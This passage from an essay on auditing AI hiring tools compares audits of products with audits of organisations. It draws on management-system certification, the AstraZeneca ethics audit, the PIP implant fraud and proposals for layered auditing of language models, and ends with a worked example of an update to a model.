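Under the international rules for certification bodies, a certificate for a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 lasts three years. Auditors first read the organisation's documents and then examine the management system at work. They return for a surveillance audit at least once a year and carry out a full reassessment before the certificate expires. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

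The AI Act does not set such a cycle for EN 18286. The software company does not need a certificate for its quality system, though it could buy one. If a notified body has approved a provider's quality system, the Act requires periodic audits but does not set their frequency.

If the developer replaces its model every six weeks, about 26 versions will pass through the hiring tool during one three-year certificate. A yearly test of the tool would miss nearly all of them, but an auditor of the management system can examine records of all the past year's replacements at each yearly visit, then pick three and trace each from the developer's notice to the software company's decision. Yearly visits are therefore much less of a problem for the systemic approach, provided that the auditor examines past changes and doesn't just read policies.

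### The AstraZeneca audit

Few researchers have observed such an audit from inside. For *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) spent 12 months observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit with an outside auditor. An ethics-based audit checks whether an organisation acts consistently with ethical principles that it or someone else has set in advance. The 2021 audit used AstraZeneca's own principles for data and AI as its criteria.

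Earlier research on ethics-based auditing had concentrated on metrics and software tools. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were the familiar ones of running a large company: getting decentralised departments to follow common standards, deciding what the audit covered, telling staff about new procedures and getting them accepted, and measuring whether the audit had changed outcomes.

The first two difficulties would affect an audit of the AI developer directly. Its research group might have a careful release procedure that a product team in another country has never used. If a department describes a ranking program as ordinary statistics, the program may be left out of an audit of "AI" even though no one meant to hide it.

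The case is good evidence of what makes such audits difficult but weak evidence of whether they help, because it covers one company and has no comparable unaudited company. AstraZeneca also funded the research, as Mökander discloses, and this made three years of contact with its staff possible. Mökander concludes that well-designed audits help organisations identify and mitigate some ethical risks, but have significant conceptual, technical and institutional limits. For an employer, the most important finding is that outcomes are hard to measure, so a company can complete the whole audit and still not know whether its systems treat people better.

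### Can a sound process vouch for future versions?

The main argument for the systemic approach is that an auditor who cannot test July's model in March can still learn something about it by examining the company's procedure, because the same people will follow that procedure in July. If the software company tests every candidate version on 2,000 CVs and has twice refused to release one that failed, an employer has a reason to expect that it will also refuse to release the next one that fails.

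An invented example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose nine new models arrive in a year, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being unacceptably unfair. A good release procedure stops 90 per cent of the unfair ones. The chance that at least one gets through during the year is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.1)⁹ = 0.17,

or 17 per cent. With a poor procedure that stops only 10 per cent of them, it is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.9)⁹ = 0.83.

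The objection to the systemic approach is that an auditor who reads the paperwork will pass both companies, because they might have the same written policy, committee and forms. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described financial auditing in 1997 as a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Safety audits have also been known to turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and makes people less careful because they believe someone has checked.

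The objection is right about audits of documents, but an auditor can also test the release procedure itself. They could prepare ten versions of the hiring tool with known faults, such as an added instruction that lowers the scores of parents returning to work. The company's staff would then put them through the normal release procedure without knowing which versions were faulty. A procedure that stops 90 per cent of such faults will usually stop nine or ten of the ten, while one that stops half has only about a 5 per cent chance of stopping eight or more. The exercise costs little compared with a full audit, and good paperwork won't help a company pass it.

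Success would still show only that the procedure can detect the kinds of fault the auditor planted. A procedure that reliably detects bias against women, for example, may have no test for bias against people with foreign degrees.

### Certified management systems in other industries

Other industries have used certified management systems for decades, so there is some evidence on whether they improve results. David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies in 2010, comparing adopters of ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, with similar companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and workforces grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The companies chose whether to adopt the standard, so part of the difference may be because adopters were already better managed.

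The evidence on pollution is closer to the case of AI, because the harm falls on outsiders. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record. But all these facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act, and emissions are fairly easy to measure. The study supports adding certification to legal limits and measurement, but doesn't show that certification can replace them.

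The approach failed badly at the French breast-implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Under EU law, the German certification body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and the design file for its implants. PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not test the implants. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given PIP implants to hundreds of thousands of women.

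The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the law at the time placed no general duty on certifiers to make unannounced visits or inspect devices, unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's newer law on medical devices responded to this failure of systemic oversight by adding product review. Certifiers must now audit the quality system at least once a year, arrive unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

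For the hiring tool, secret test CVs would serve the same purpose as an unannounced test of implants.

### Auditing the company, the model and the application

In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose combining model reviews with oversight of the organisation through three audits. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes a language model. A model audit tests the model after its main training but before release. An application audit examines a product built with the model. They accept that methods already exist for each audit and see their contribution as linking the three, so that the results of each are used in the others.

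In the hiring case, the governance auditor might find that the developer announces new models only two weeks ahead, so the application auditor would know that the software company needs a test it can complete in that time. The model auditor might find that the new model rates some first names lower, and the application auditor could then look for that pattern in the CV scores. If the application auditor finds that older women lose points, the governance auditor can ask why the developer's own tests missed it.

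This divides the work better than sending one auditor to do everything, because the developer and the software company hold different evidence. But the plan is weak on updates, because the model audit takes place before release. A developer that retrains a released model could argue that the audit has already happened. Auditors with different clients and confidentiality agreements would also have to share information, and the AI developer has little reason to share a bad result with another company's auditor. Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave aside who should carry out the audits and how to make sure that companies act on them.

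Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Their concern is dangerous capabilities, and they argue that tests of a model before release become less informative as more of its ability comes from elsewhere. They describe three such sources:

- Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing power while it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
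- Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and other software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to tools such as a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and its testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

The argument also applies to fairness, although the paper does not make this point. The hiring tool could start to treat applicants differently if it reasons for longer, gains web search or receives an employer's confidential staff records, even though the model has not changed since the auditor approved it.

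Goemans and colleagues therefore want to supplement model governance with other kinds. System governance would give some responsibility to companies that build unusually capable products on someone else's model. Entity governance would examine the structure, incentives and culture of the organisations involved, and could extend to registration or licensing. They also discuss oversight of AI agents and of cloud providers, where they acknowledge large legal and technical obstacles.

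The paper calls entity governance "a foundational layer rather than a standalone solution", for reasons that match the experience of other industries. Compliance can become a formality, licences may protect established companies from competitors, and entity governance works badly where nobody is clearly responsible, as with openly released models. Nine of the paper's eleven contributors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if more responsibility moved to the companies that build on its models. However, the paper would still have developers continue to assess their models and explain to the companies that build on them what the tests did and did not cover.

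### The May update under both approaches

Suppose both kinds of auditor examine the hiring tool in March, the AI developer's new model then lowers the women's impact ratio from 0.875 to 0.70, and the auditors return in June.

| What happened | Review of the tool | Oversight of the organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The women's impact ratio fell to 0.70 | Found in June, when the auditor repeats the test | Found only if the software company measured it |
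| The new model reached applicants without a test, because the tool called an alias | Missed, unless the auditor asks how the tool calls the model | Found in March, before the update |
| The developer's release tests included no hiring tasks | Missed | Found, if the developer admits the auditor |
| Rejected women complained in May and the support desk did not tell the engineers | Missed | Found in June by tracing a complaint |

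The reviewer has the stronger evidence of harm. A ratio of 0.70 gives an employer grounds to stop using the tool, and a rejected applicant could show the figure to a lawyer. But by June the tool has been rejecting people unfairly for several weeks. The systemic auditor could have prevented that in March by insisting on a fixed snapshot, but had no figure to prove that anyone would be harmed, and the software company might have delayed acting on the recommendation.

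The result changes if the software company follows all its procedures. It calls a snapshot of the model, reads the developer's notice and runs the 2,000 CVs through the new model in April. The women's ratio is 0.86, so the responsible manager approves the release and signs the form. The systemic auditor traces the change in June and finds nothing wrong. But the ratio for women aged 45 and over has fallen to 0.64, which the company's test doesn't show because it compares only men with women.

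A reviewer who tests every combination of sex and age would find this at once. The software company could then return to the old snapshot and add the missing comparison to its release test. If the July model has the same fault, the company's own engineers should catch it before it affects any applicant.
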